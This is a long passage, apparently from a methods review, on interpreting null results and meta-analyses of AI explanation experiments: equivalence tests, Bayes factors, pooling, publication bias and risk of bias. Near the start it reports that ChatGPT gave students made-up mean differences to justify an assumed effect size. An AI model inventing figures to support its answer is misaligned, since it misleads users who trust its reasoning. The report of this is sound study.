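Difficulty may be part of the reason. In *PowerMeter*, Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) asked 60 computer science students how many participants a planned study needed. The students had attended lectures on power analysis, and the instructions specified the kind of test, the threshold and the power. Of the 29 who used G*Power, a standard program for such calculations, only 14 entered all three correctly. With the researchers' own step-by-step tool, 44 of 60 did.

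Students who asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, got these settings right in 30 of 31 cases. But ChatGPT often assumed an effect size of 0.5 and, when students asked why, gave made-up mean differences to fit. The assumed effect size matters most here, because a researcher who accepted 0.5 for an experiment on explanations would recruit 63 people per group and, if the true effect is 0.09, have about an 8% chance of a significant result. Under guidelines from Wharton (2021), researchers should choose the smallest effect they want to detect before collecting data, and base it on theory and past results in their own area instead of generic labels.

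### Equivalence tests

A significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of zero. To claim that explanations make no practical difference, researchers need to show that the data are hard to reconcile with a difference large enough to matter. They therefore need to set the smallest effect of interest in advance.

Suppose a hospital decides that explanations are worth the trouble only if they change accuracy by at least 3 points. The usual equivalence test uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a gain of 3 points or more and a loss of the same size. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researchers can declare the two conditions equivalent within that margin. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out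 5% at one end.

Two invented experiments both find that explanations raise accuracy by 0.5 points:

| Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.2 = −1.5 to 2.5 | equivalent within 3 points |
| 2.5 points | 0.5 ± 1.645 × 2.5 = −3.6 to 4.6 | inconclusive |

Neither difference is significant, so a paper that reported only "no significant difference" would make the two results look the same. But the first is evidence that explanations have no effect large enough to matter by the hospital's standard, while the second is almost no evidence either way. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the first result would require about 140 people per group and the second about 32.

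If explanations make no difference, researchers need about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. If explanations add 1 point, the number rises to about 310. With 50 people per group, no result can pass, because the interval extends 3.3 points either side of the estimate and so can't fit inside the 3-point margin even if the two groups score identically. Alufaisan and colleagues could not have shown equivalence within 3 points on either of their datasets, whatever their results.

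A difference can also be both significant and equivalent. If a very large experiment found a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 0.4, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7. Explanations would then have a real effect that is too small to matter to this hospital.

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can make almost any null result count as equivalence. In the first invented experiment, a margin of 3 points gives equivalence and a margin of 2 does not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses the narrowest margins its data would support, and rightly describes them as "exclusion bounds", limits on how large an effect could be, rather than claiming equivalence.

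The same approach works for older experiments that set no margin. The intervals below are approximate, and the 3-point margin is only an illustration.

| Comparison of explained with unexplained advice | Difference in points | 90% interval | Rules out 3 points either way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, highlights (Bansal and colleagues) | −1 | −2.4 to +0.4 | yes |
| Melanoma (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) | +0.9 | −0.7 to +2.5 | yes, if practice had no effect |
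| Toxic comments, highlights (Carton and colleagues) | −0.1 | −3 to +3 | borderline |
| Predicting GPT-4's answers (Hong and Roth) | +2 | −2 to +6 | no |
| Census incomes (Alufaisan and colleagues) | about +3 | −0.2 to +6 | no |

The beer-review and census results are both null, but the census data are compatible with a gain of 6 points. A margin of 3 points may be too wide for melanoma, where it means one more wrong diagnosis in every 33.

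### Equivalence tests on explanations

Few experiments on explanations have used such tests. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (December 2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen followed up their chess experiment with a task about Social Security, the US state pension. The 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten scenarios, seeing the best ages after each answer, and then took a test of ten more without help.

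During practice, one group of 63 saw only the best ages. Another also read placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third read actionable explanations, for example, that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. On the test, the group without explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.87 years, the placebic group by 3.05 and the actionable group by 2.52.

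The researchers set an equivalence margin of half a year for these errors and 0.1 for the bonus people earned, which could range from 0 to 1. The group with placebic explanations was equivalent to the group with none on both measures (p = 0.036 for errors and p = 0.001 for bonuses). The researchers conclude that placebic explanations have no advantage over no explanation.

This is reasonable evidence that placebic explanations, which are empty text, don't help. The evidence that they make no difference is weaker than the word "equivalent" suggests, because the margins work out at about 0.55 and 0.67 standard deviations, both larger than a conventional medium effect. The 90% interval for the difference in errors runs from about 0.1 years better with placebic explanations to nearly 0.5 years worse, so they may have done some harm.

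The margin for errors is also larger than the benefit the researchers were looking for. Actionable explanations reduced errors by 0.35 years compared with no explanation. That reduction is too small to matter by the researchers' own standard, yet they present actionable explanations as having real value. They set the margins relative to the length of each scale (errors could range from 0 to 8 years), which has little to do with how large an improvement would be worth having.

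The comparison between actionable explanations and no explanation had mixed results, with p = 0.073 for errors and p = 0.036 for bonuses. The bonus was calculated from the errors, so both measures score the same answers, and it is unclear from these data whether actionable explanations helped. Their advantage over placebic explanations was clearer (p = 0.0025 for errors).

People given placebic explanations and people given actionable ones were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (equivalence test, p = 0.048). For ratings of how much the explanations had helped people understand, the researchers found neither a significant difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.42). They report this second result as unresolved, and many papers should do the same with their null results.

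Wang and colleagues had a far larger sample and preregistered an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points. Offering an explanation made job seekers 12.8 points more likely to choose an AI hiring system, and the researchers tested whether this effect stayed the same as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. The effect grew by 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 3.0. This result meets the 5-point margin but just misses a stricter margin of 3 points.

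The result is good evidence that the value people put on an explanation doesn't depend much on the error rate, though 5 points is a wide margin when the whole effect is under 13. It concerns only whether the effect changed, so it doesn't suggest that explanations made no difference to people's choices.

Researchers who care only about harm can use a one-sided version. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether people became worse at predicting an AI's decisions as its explanations became less correct. It paired each test for a reduction in accuracy with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a reduction larger than some margin. The margin was 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. With both tests, researchers can tell whether they have ruled out a reduction that large or merely failed to detect one.

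### Bayes factors

Some researchers instead use a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no effect means the data are four times as probable if explanations have no effect as they are if explanations have one.

The probability of the data if explanations work is difficult to calculate, because researchers have to specify which effects they would expect and how probable each one is. The inconclusive experiment above found a difference of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 2.5. If the expected effects are spread widely around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the Bayes factor is about 4 in favour of no effect, because large effects would rarely produce a difference this close to zero. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, which is more realistic for explanations,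 the Bayes factor is about 1.3, which is almost no evidence either way.

A Bayes factor can favour no effect when an equivalence test on the same data is inconclusive. The Bayes factor compares zero with a particular range of alternatives, while the equivalence test tests whether the data exclude every effect beyond the margin. Data can therefore provide evidence against effects of 10 points without ruling out an effect of 4.

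*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) studied language models' tendency to give in to users. In one comparison, the estimated difference was 4.3 percentage points and the Bayes factor was almost 4 in favour of no effect, but the data could exclude only differences larger than 9 points. In another, the Bayes factor was about 12 and the equivalence test passed with a margin of 4.5 points. The paper treats only the second kind of result as a confirmed null.

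The disagreement can also go the other way. If a huge experiment found a gain of 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.3, the Bayes factor would be several hundred to one in favour of an effect (with expected effects of around 2 points), and the result would easily pass the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. Both results would be correct, because the effect would be real but too small to matter to the hospital.

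### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers or reviewers sometimes calculate the study's power as though the observed difference were the true one. They may then argue that low power explains the null result. Replication Index, a blog about research in psychology, notes that dozens of articles have warned against this practice.

The calculation adds nothing because it uses the same information as the p-value. The p-value depends on how many standard errors the observed difference is from zero, and so does the power calculated from it. For a simple comparison of two groups, each p-value converts to one figure for power:

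| p-value | Power calculated from the observed effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.28 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 8% |

When power is calculated from the observed effect, every null result has a power of about 50% or less, however many thousands of people took part. Reporting that a study with p = 0.6 had only 8% power adds no information beyond the p-value. It can also lead a reader to dismiss a very large experiment as too small. If such an experiment finds a difference close to zero, its calculated power will be little more than 5%, even though the result is strong evidence against any useful benefit.

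Power is still worth calculating after a study if the assumed effect comes from outside that study, such as from earlier experiments or a judgement about what would matter in practice. Gelman and Carlin recommend this.

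## What the pooled data show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can detect effects too small for any single experiment to detect. Meta-analyses on AI explanations are easy to misread because they differ in what they pool. Some compare advice with explanations to advice without them. Others compare people with AI help to people without it, and check whether the benefit was larger in studies that happened to provide explanations. Another pools correlations between explainability and trust.

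### How random-effects pooling works

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published the first meta-analysis in this area, and their figures show how the method works. They converted each result to Hedges' g and calculated its sampling variance, which is the square of its standard error and is smaller for larger groups. They then estimated how far the true effects differ from study to study, by checking how much more the results were scattered than chance alone would explain. Statisticians call this quantity the between-study variance and write it τ² (tau squared). In these data it was 0.074. Each result's weight in the pooled average is:

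weight = 1 / (sampling variance + τ²)

The largest comparison involved 312 people who identified dog breeds in photographs, and one of the smaller ones involved 23 people who chose insulin doses. Their weights were roughly:

dog breeds: 1 / (0.013 + 0.074) = 11.5

insulin doses: 1 / (0.24 + 0.074) = 3.2

The dog-breed result therefore has 3.6 times the weight of the insulin result. If the researchers had assumed that explanations have the same effect everywhere, τ² would be zero and the dog-breed result would have about 18 times the weight. The random-effects method gives it less weight because even a large experiment on dog breeds can precisely estimate the effect of explanations only for that task.

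Heterogeneity is the variation in results that sampling error doesn't account for. To measure it, researchers add up each result's squared distance from the average, in standard errors, and call the total Q. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would average one less than the number of results. Schemmer and colleagues had 11 results, so they would have expected about 10, but Q was 23.24:

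I² = (23.24 − 10) / 23.24 = 57%

The prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. Explanations could therefore do substantial good in one setting and substantial harm in another. I² doesn't show how widely the true effects vary, because it is a proportion.

### Explained against unexplained advice

Schemmer and colleagues found 33 relevant articles but could use only nine, largely because the others lacked necessary figures or measured something other than accuracy on classification tasks. Six of the nine included a group that received AI advice without explanations, which gave 11 comparisons with 999 participants. The pooled effect of adding explanations was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30 (p = 0.53). The result is inconclusive because the interval includes both a small harm and a benefit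 somewhat larger than the conventional "small" effect.

Two of the 11 results account for about two-thirds of Q. One is an effect of 1.36 from the insulin experiment, where people saw similar past cases. The other is an effect of −0.55, with an interval that excludes zero, from the criminal defendant task in Alufaisan and colleagues' study. But that study reported no significant difference between any two groups on the task. Schemmer and colleagues had to read many figures off published charts, so their entry for it may be inaccurate.

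The pooled data also include confidence scores as a type of explanation. Two of the 11 comparisons, including the one on dog breeds, tested only these scores. Without those two, the pooled effect is about 0.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4, so the result is still inconclusive.

Haag pooled the same comparison across 27 articles, three times as many as the earlier analysis. Their 33 experiments yielded 68 comparisons between explained and advice-only groups, with 7,706 participants. The pooled effect was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16 (p = 0.02) and an I² of 50%. The two analyses found effects of nearly the same size, but only the larger one is precise enough to exclude zero. They aren't independent, because they share several experiments and Haag took some missing standard deviations from the earlier analysis.

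For the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, Haag counts the AI's recommendation plus its confidence as unexplained advice, whereas Schemmer and colleagues count it as explained advice and so had no advice-only group. Haag acknowledges that mixing bare predictions with predictions plus confidence may have affected the estimate. If confidence scores are useful on their own, the benefit of explanations over bare predictions could be somewhat larger than 0.09.

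People given explained advice outperformed unaided people by 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76) across 38 comparisons with 4,589 participants. Most of that benefit evidently comes from the advice. Subtracting the 0.09 estimated for explanations leaves 0.43 for the advice, but this figure is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of experiments. The benefit varied a great deal between comparisons (I² = 86%).

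### How null results add up to a significant effect

Most of the individual experiments had null results, yet Haag's pooled effect is significant. If 68 experiments each compared two groups of 57 people, about the average size in Haag's data, and explanations had a true effect of 0.09 in all of them, the standard error of each estimate would be about 0.19. Each experiment would have only about an 8% chance of a significant result, so about 63 of the 68 would have null results.

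The chance errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they largely cancel out in the average:

standard error of the average = 0.19 / √68 = 0.023

The true effect is about four times this standard error, so the pooled result would almost certainly be significant. Someone who only counted the experiments would find 63 null results and 5 significant ones, and might conclude that explanations do nothing.

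Haag's estimate is less certain than in this idealised case. The true effects vary, which raises the standard error to about 0.038 and brings the lower end of the interval close to zero. The 68 comparisons also come from at most 33 experiments. Where several explained groups shared one advice-only group, Haag divided that group between them, which avoids counting the same people twice. But results from the same experiment also share a task, an AI system and a pool of participants, so they tend to be similar, and treating them as separate studies probably makes the interval too narrow. The effect is no longer significant when Haag removes the experiments with the highest risk of bias.

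The true effects vary a good deal around the average. An I² of 50% means that about half the variation in results comes from differences between true effects and the rest from sampling error. For experiments of average size, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.19 in the true effects. If they follow a bell curve around 0.09, about a third of them are negative, meaning that explanations make people less accurate in those settings.

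Haag suggests that a few unusual conditions cause most of this variation, because removing the five most extreme results cut I² to 15% and left the pooled effect almost unchanged, at 0.10. This is weak evidence, since removing the most extreme results from any set makes the rest look more alike, and about three of the 68 results would have exceeded Haag's cut-off by chance.

### What an effect of 0.09 is worth

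An effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues list, scores in the groups given explanations had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, so the benefit would be about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

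A more accurate AI might improve human accuracy as much as explanations do. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, each extra point of AI accuracy was associated with about 0.7 points more human accuracy. At that rate, making the AI 1.3 points more accurate would match a gain of about 0.9 points from explanations. An organisation that already has explanations might still want to show them, but one that would have to pay for them could reasonably spend the money on improving the model instead.

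The pooled effect also doesn't show whether people accepted more advice or became better at judging it. Of the nine articles Schemmer and colleagues reviewed, three had evidence of greater acceptance, but only one, the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, had evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Haag could not test whether the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, because too few papers reported the necessary information.

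Haag did compare types of explanation, again using advice-only groups as the baseline:

| Type of explanation | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual, including rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution has a significant effect, but this doesn't show that it is the best type of explanation. The three effects don't differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), and 0.11 is well within the intervals for the other two types. Feature attribution's modest effect is significant because its interval is the narrowest of the three.

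Haag interprets the result through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the way information is presented suits the task. A heatmap might suit one task and not another, so an explanation's type alone would not predict whether it helps. This is plausible, but the analysis doesn't test it, because Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task. Imprecise estimates for two of the three types could also produce the null result.

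### Comparing studies with and without explanations

Some meta-analyses treat the presence of an explanation as one of many features that vary from study to study. Comparing different studies in this way gives much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one experiment, because studies with and without explanations usually differ in other ways too.

In an analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, people given explained AI advice did better than unaided people by 0.72 when the task used text but by only 0.01 when it used tables of data. They conclude that explained AI help is more effective on text. But seven of the eight results for tables concern predictions about criminal defendants, which are hard for people and AI alike, while the text tasks included reviews, law-school questions and short biographies. The difference could be due to the subject of the task as easily as to the format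 of the data. Because the comparison is with unaided people, it could equally be due to the advice itself rather than the explanation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which reported how well people and AI performed separately and together. Some of the 370 effect sizes came from the same participants, so the model groups them by experiment. On average, people with AI help outperformed unaided people by an effect size of 0.64, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

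Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over unaided people was 0.62 in the 142 effect sizes where people saw explanations and 0.65 in the 228 where they did not. This comparison mixes two things:

difference in gains = effect of explanations + difference in how much the advice helped

Comparing separate studies can make explanations look helpful when they aren't, because the tasks also differ. Suppose one study gives explained advice on fake reviews, where the AI is far better than people, and accuracy rises by 20 points. Another gives advice without explanations on beer reviews, where people are already good, and accuracy rises by 3 points. The gain in the explained study is 17 points larger even if its explanations did nothing. If researchers instead tended to add explanations where advice was less useful, the same comparison would hide a real benefit. Some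 experiments in the database tested advice both with and without explanations, but the published analysis doesn't separate those direct comparisons from the rest.

The null result is also fairly imprecise. Treating the two sets of effect sizes as independent gives a difference of −0.03, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.14. This interval includes Haag's estimate of 0.09, so the two analyses are compatible. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) conclude that explanations have no impact on average, and suggest that researchers might give them less attention. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that the presence of an explanation doesn't predict how much AI help improves performance.

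### The 2026 update

The same researchers reached a different result two years later with studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, it had included 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI help outperformed unaided people, with an average effect size of 0.53. The gain was significantly larger in studies where the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

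The baseline is unaided people, so this result doesn't measure what an explanation adds to advice. The comparison is again between studies as well as within them. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) say that their tests of such features are exploratory and don't establish causes. They tested each feature separately, although the features overlap, and did not correct for the number of tests. The lack of correction probably matters less than the overlap. If they tested about a dozen features, as in 2024, a strict correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004, and the result would still be significant.

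Several of the other features could account for the larger gains. In experiments that also measured the AI's performance alone, people gained more when the AI was better than they were (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was also larger in decision tasks than in creative ones. An AI can explain a diagnosis it recommends, but it often has nothing to explain when it helps to write a story. If explanations were more common in decision tasks, the studies with explanations would show larger gains even if nobody read the explanations. Participants recruited from online work platforms also gained less than other participants, so a difference in recruitment between studies with and without explanations could also produce the larger gains.

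Generative AI also makes "explanation" harder to define. A chatbot's answer to a medical question often includes reasons whether or not the researchers asked for them. A longer answer may also contain facts that help with the task, and asking a model to reason can change its conclusion, as happened with GPT-4 and the radiologists. The studies labeled as having explanations may therefore partly be those in which the AI gave more or better help.

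Explanations may also have improved. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older systems, whose explanations often consisted of highlights or feature scores. Language models can write an argument that a reader can follow and check, and Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from such explanations on law-school questions. But the newer analysis also has five times as many effect sizes, so it could have detected a difference that the older one missed, even if explanations have not changed.

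The agents may also have made errors. In one check, an AI agent from a different company re-examined 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is reassuring about the numbers, but if the agents had made errors in one paper in ten, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 4% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits that also check how the agents code features such as explanations.

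The database could provide better evidence if the researchers analyzed only experiments that tested the same AI's output both with and without explanations. This would remove most of the differences in task, participants and model between the two conditions.

### Explainability and stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Their search of three databases for papers that mentioned both terms returned 1,305 records. Included studies had to report statistics such as a correlation coefficient, means and variances, and composite reliability, which indicates how consistently the items on a questionnaire measure the same thing.

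These criteria favour surveys over experiments. In a typical survey, people rate how understandable a system seems and how much they trust it, and the researchers correlate the two ratings. Atf and Lewis did not require studies to have a group without explanations and mention no such groups in their analysis. They also do not describe how they converted results from any experiments they included into correlations.

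The random-effects correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.218 and an I² of 78%. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Atf and Lewis call this relationship "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results, and "weak" is correct on the scale they use. They also report two different test statistics, 17.1 and 7.7, and only 17.1 fits the interval. They say they excluded qualitative studies, yet describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews and observation. These inconsistencies make the precise figures hard to rely on.

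Even an accurate correlation would not show that explanations increase trust. The influence could run the other way, as in the survey of physicians in Taiwan, and a well-designed product may score higher on both explanations and trust. Atf and Lewis describe a Viennese project in which local people helped create an app that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations had little effect on users' trust. They trusted the app largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company.

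Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but their analysis measures a correlation between perceived explainability and trust, so it can't show that one causes the other. It also isn't evidence against the null results on trust among clinicians and other groups. Those experiments tested whether adding an explanation changed people's ratings, and the correlation could exist even if no such experiment found an effect.

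### What pooling leaves out

Haag found articles that tested how explanations affect human performance, then excluded some to make the experiments comparable. Of these, 47 had unsuitable designs, mostly ones in which the same people worked under several conditions, and 37 didn't measure performance as right or wrong decisions. Another 19 gave no explanation during the task, 15 asked people to predict what the AI would do, and 8 didn't include a standard deviation, which their authors couldn't supply.

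The first of these exclusions removes designs like those of the melanoma and neurosurgery experiments, so the pooled effect is weak evidence about doctors. Haag's reason is sound, because practice can affect people's later scores, but the choice of design can also affect the size of the measured gain. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, gains over unaided people were 0.74 in repeated-measures designs and 0.52 in designs with separate groups, a significant difference (p = 0.029).

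The pooled data cover only right-or-wrong decisions, so they leave out house-price estimates and similar tasks. This excludes the experiments in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people the model could make them worse at correcting its mistakes. The data also leave out explanations given only during practice, which excludes tests of learning such as the chess experiment.

Pooling can't reveal opposite effects that cancelled out within the original experiments. To find them, researchers would have to pool acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately.

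The average also reflects the explanations that researchers have tested most, which in Haag's data were mostly techniques applied to a finished model, such as highlights and feature scores. The estimate of 0.09 is therefore a poor guide to written explanations from recent language models. In direct comparisons of those, the gain in accuracy ranged from not significant with GPT-4o to 24 points with ChatGPT-5.

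## Whether publication bias shapes the record

A meta-analyst can pool only the experiments that researchers wrote up and made available. If some results are more likely than others to be made available, the average will be wrong however many studies it includes. This problem, called publication bias, matters more than usual here because the pooled benefit of adding explanations to AI advice, 0.09 in Haag's analysis, is so small that a preference for favourable results could have produced much of it. A preference for surprising failures would hide part of a real benefit.

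### How the tests work

A funnel plot has one point for each comparison. The horizontal axis shows the effect size and the vertical axis shows the standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Results from small studies scatter widely and results from large ones stay close to the average, so the points should form a symmetrical, upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished, one of the lower corners will be empty.

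Suppose that explanations have no effect at all and journals accept only significant benefits. The smallest benefit that could appear in print would depend on the size of the study:

| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The smallest published studies would report the largest benefits, although every true effect is zero.

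Egger's regression test puts a number on this pattern. The analyst takes the effect size and standard error of every comparison and fits a line:

effect size / standard error = intercept + slope × (1 / standard error)

Multiplying through by the standard error gives a version that is easier to read:

effect size = slope + intercept × standard error

The slope is the predicted effect for an infinitely large study. The intercept measures how steeply effects rise as studies become less precise, and it should be close to zero if small and large studies find similar effects. In the extreme example above it would be about 2.3, because benefits that reach significance by chance average about 2.3 standard errors.

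Trim-and-fill uses the same effect sizes and standard errors to estimate how many studies are missing. The analyst removes the most extreme results from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, then uses those to locate the centre. The analyst then restores the removed results, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average. If three small studies have effects of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the centre is at 0.1, the invented studies have effects of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6.

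Selective publication is only one possible cause of a lopsided funnel plot. Researchers who expect a large effect recruit fewer people, and if they are right, small studies will show larger effects even when every study is published. Small studies may also present explanations differently. A laboratory can bring in 25 doctors and walk them through each explanation, while an online experiment with 500 people may show them a heatmap for a few seconds. Weaker methods in small studies can also inflate effects. Some of the pattern can come from the way the standard error is calculated, because the standard error of Hedges' g depends partly on g itself. With 25 people per group, it is 0.28 for an effect of zero and 0.30 for an effect of 1.

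A symmetrical funnel plot does not prove that the record is complete. If journals favour significant results in either direction, the plot can lack points in the middle and still be symmetrical. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) coloured the points in their funnel plots by significance so that a shortage of non-significant results would be visible.

### What the tests found

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Egger's test (95% interval) | Other check |
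|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | explained advice against advice only | 0.27 (−0.54 to 1.07), p = 0.52 | none |
| Haag | explained advice against no help | 0.72 (−2.44 to 3.87), p = 0.66 | none |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | people with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.67 (−2.39 to 1.04), p = 0.44 | rank correlation, p = 0.12 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | people with AI against people alone | 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16), p = 0.002 | rank correlation, p < 0.001 |
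| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | people with AI against the better of the two alone | p = 0.098 | trim-and-fill added no studies |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | people with AI against people alone | p < 0.001 | trim-and-fill added no studies |
| Atf and Lewis | correlation of explainability with trust | none | inspection of a funnel plot |

Only the first row directly measures what explanations add. The same experiment can find that people do much better with AI advice than without it, which researchers have every reason to publish, and that explanations make no significant difference. A preference for publishing such gains would exaggerate the value of AI advice, but it would not show whether null results on explanations go unpublished.

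Haag concludes from the first row that selective publication is unlikely to have biased the results. The interval is too wide to support that. The average comparison in these data has a standard error of about 0.19, so the amount that small-study effects add to a typical result would be:

best estimate: 0.27 × 0.19 = 0.05

upper limit: 1.07 × 0.19 = 0.20

lower limit: −0.54 × 0.19 = −0.10

The pooled effect is only 0.09. Taken at face value, the best estimate is that small-study effects account for about half of it. At the upper limit, they would account for more than all of it. At the lower limit, the true benefit would be about twice the published one.

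The test rules out a record consisting only of significant benefits, since 2.3 is far outside the interval, but it would usually miss milder selective publication. Suppose explanations have no effect, and researchers publish every significant benefit but only one in five of their other results. The intercept would then average about 0.2 and the pooled effect about 0.04. Because Haag's intercept has a standard error of about 0.4, the test would detect this selection only about 8% of the time. The earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues had just 11 comparisons of explained with unexplained advice, too few for any such test to be informative.

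**Gains over unaided people.** In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller studies reported larger gains from AI help. If the 2024 coefficient is per unit of standard error, as the 2026 one is, a study with a standard error of 0.3 would report a gain about 0.4 larger than one with a standard error of 0.1. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) call this potential evidence of publication bias, and suggest that many researchers and journals are mainly interested in whether AI improves on people working alone. They did not correct the pooled gain, partly because correction methods can overcorrect.

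Other differences between studies could make the funnel plot asymmetric. In the 2024 data, gains were larger when the same people worked with and without AI, a design that needs fewer participants. In the 2026 data, gains were smaller among workers from online platforms, where large samples are cheap.

In 2026, Egger's test found clear asymmetry, but trim-and-fill added no studies. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the trim-and-fill result can't fully settle whether publication bias shapes the record. The method depends on an excess of extreme results on one side, so it can miss a gradual asymmetry.

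The tilt may bear indirectly on explanations. If the 2026 studies in which the AI explained its decisions were also smaller on average, small-study effects could account for part of the larger gains they found over unaided people.

The absence of significant asymmetry is also weak evidence against publication bias in comparisons of people working with AI to whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. The 2024 interval is wide, and only 54 experiments in the 2026 data measured the AI's performance alone.

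For trust, Atf and Lewis judged their funnel plot symmetrical without running a formal test, and concluded that publication bias was minimal. They also point out that most studies fall inside the funnel's boundaries, but those boundaries only show how far sampling error alone would scatter the results, not whether any studies are missing.

Atf and Lewis's two pooled averages offer a slightly better check. A random-effects average gives small studies more weight than a fixed-effect average does, so it should be higher if small studies report stronger correlations. It was slightly lower, at 0.196 compared with 0.204, which is mildly reassuring about small studies. But Atf and Lewis included only studies that reported the statistics they needed, and researchers may be more likely to report full statistics when they find a relationship than when they don't.

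### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias with RoB 2, a standard checklist for randomised trials. It covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned treatment, whether outcome data are missing, how they measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Haag rated 17 experiments as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The most common problem was that researchers didn't explain how they had allocated participants or check whether the groups were alike at the start. Others excluded eligible participants after assigning them to groups.

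The benefit of explained over unexplained advice was larger in the weaker experiments:

| Risk of bias | Pooled effect | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | < 0.01 |

The p-value and interval in the middle row are inconsistent, because a p-value of 0.02 requires an interval that excludes zero. The interval is probably right, since its midpoint matches the effect of 0.11. It implies a p-value somewhat above 0.1, while a p-value of 0.02 would require an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.20. Haag's table has a similar mismatch for the comparison with unaided people, where it lists p < 0.001 for an interval from −0.08 to 0.81. In the text, Haag reports that p-value as 0.06, which is much closer to what the interval implies, but repeats 0.02 for the middle row above.

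If the middle group's effect is not significant, the evidence for a gradient comes almost entirely from the high-risk group. The three groups differ significantly (p = 0.02), but the high-risk group has just nine of the 68 comparisons, from four experiments. The low-risk and middle groups differ by only 0.06, well within sampling error.

Among experiments that compared people given explained advice with unaided people, those at low risk of bias found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), though the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). If poor methods generally inflated results, the low-risk experiments should have found the smaller benefit. No high-risk experiments made this comparison, so it can't show whether serious flaws would have inflated the benefit.

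Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled benefit of explanations falls from 0.09 to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15 (p = 0.06). The benefit is no longer significant, but the estimate has changed little. Before the exclusion, the data were compatible, or very nearly so, with average benefits of both zero and 0.1, and they are compatible with both afterwards. The low-risk experiments are more useful for setting an upper limit, because their interval ends at 0.14, below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

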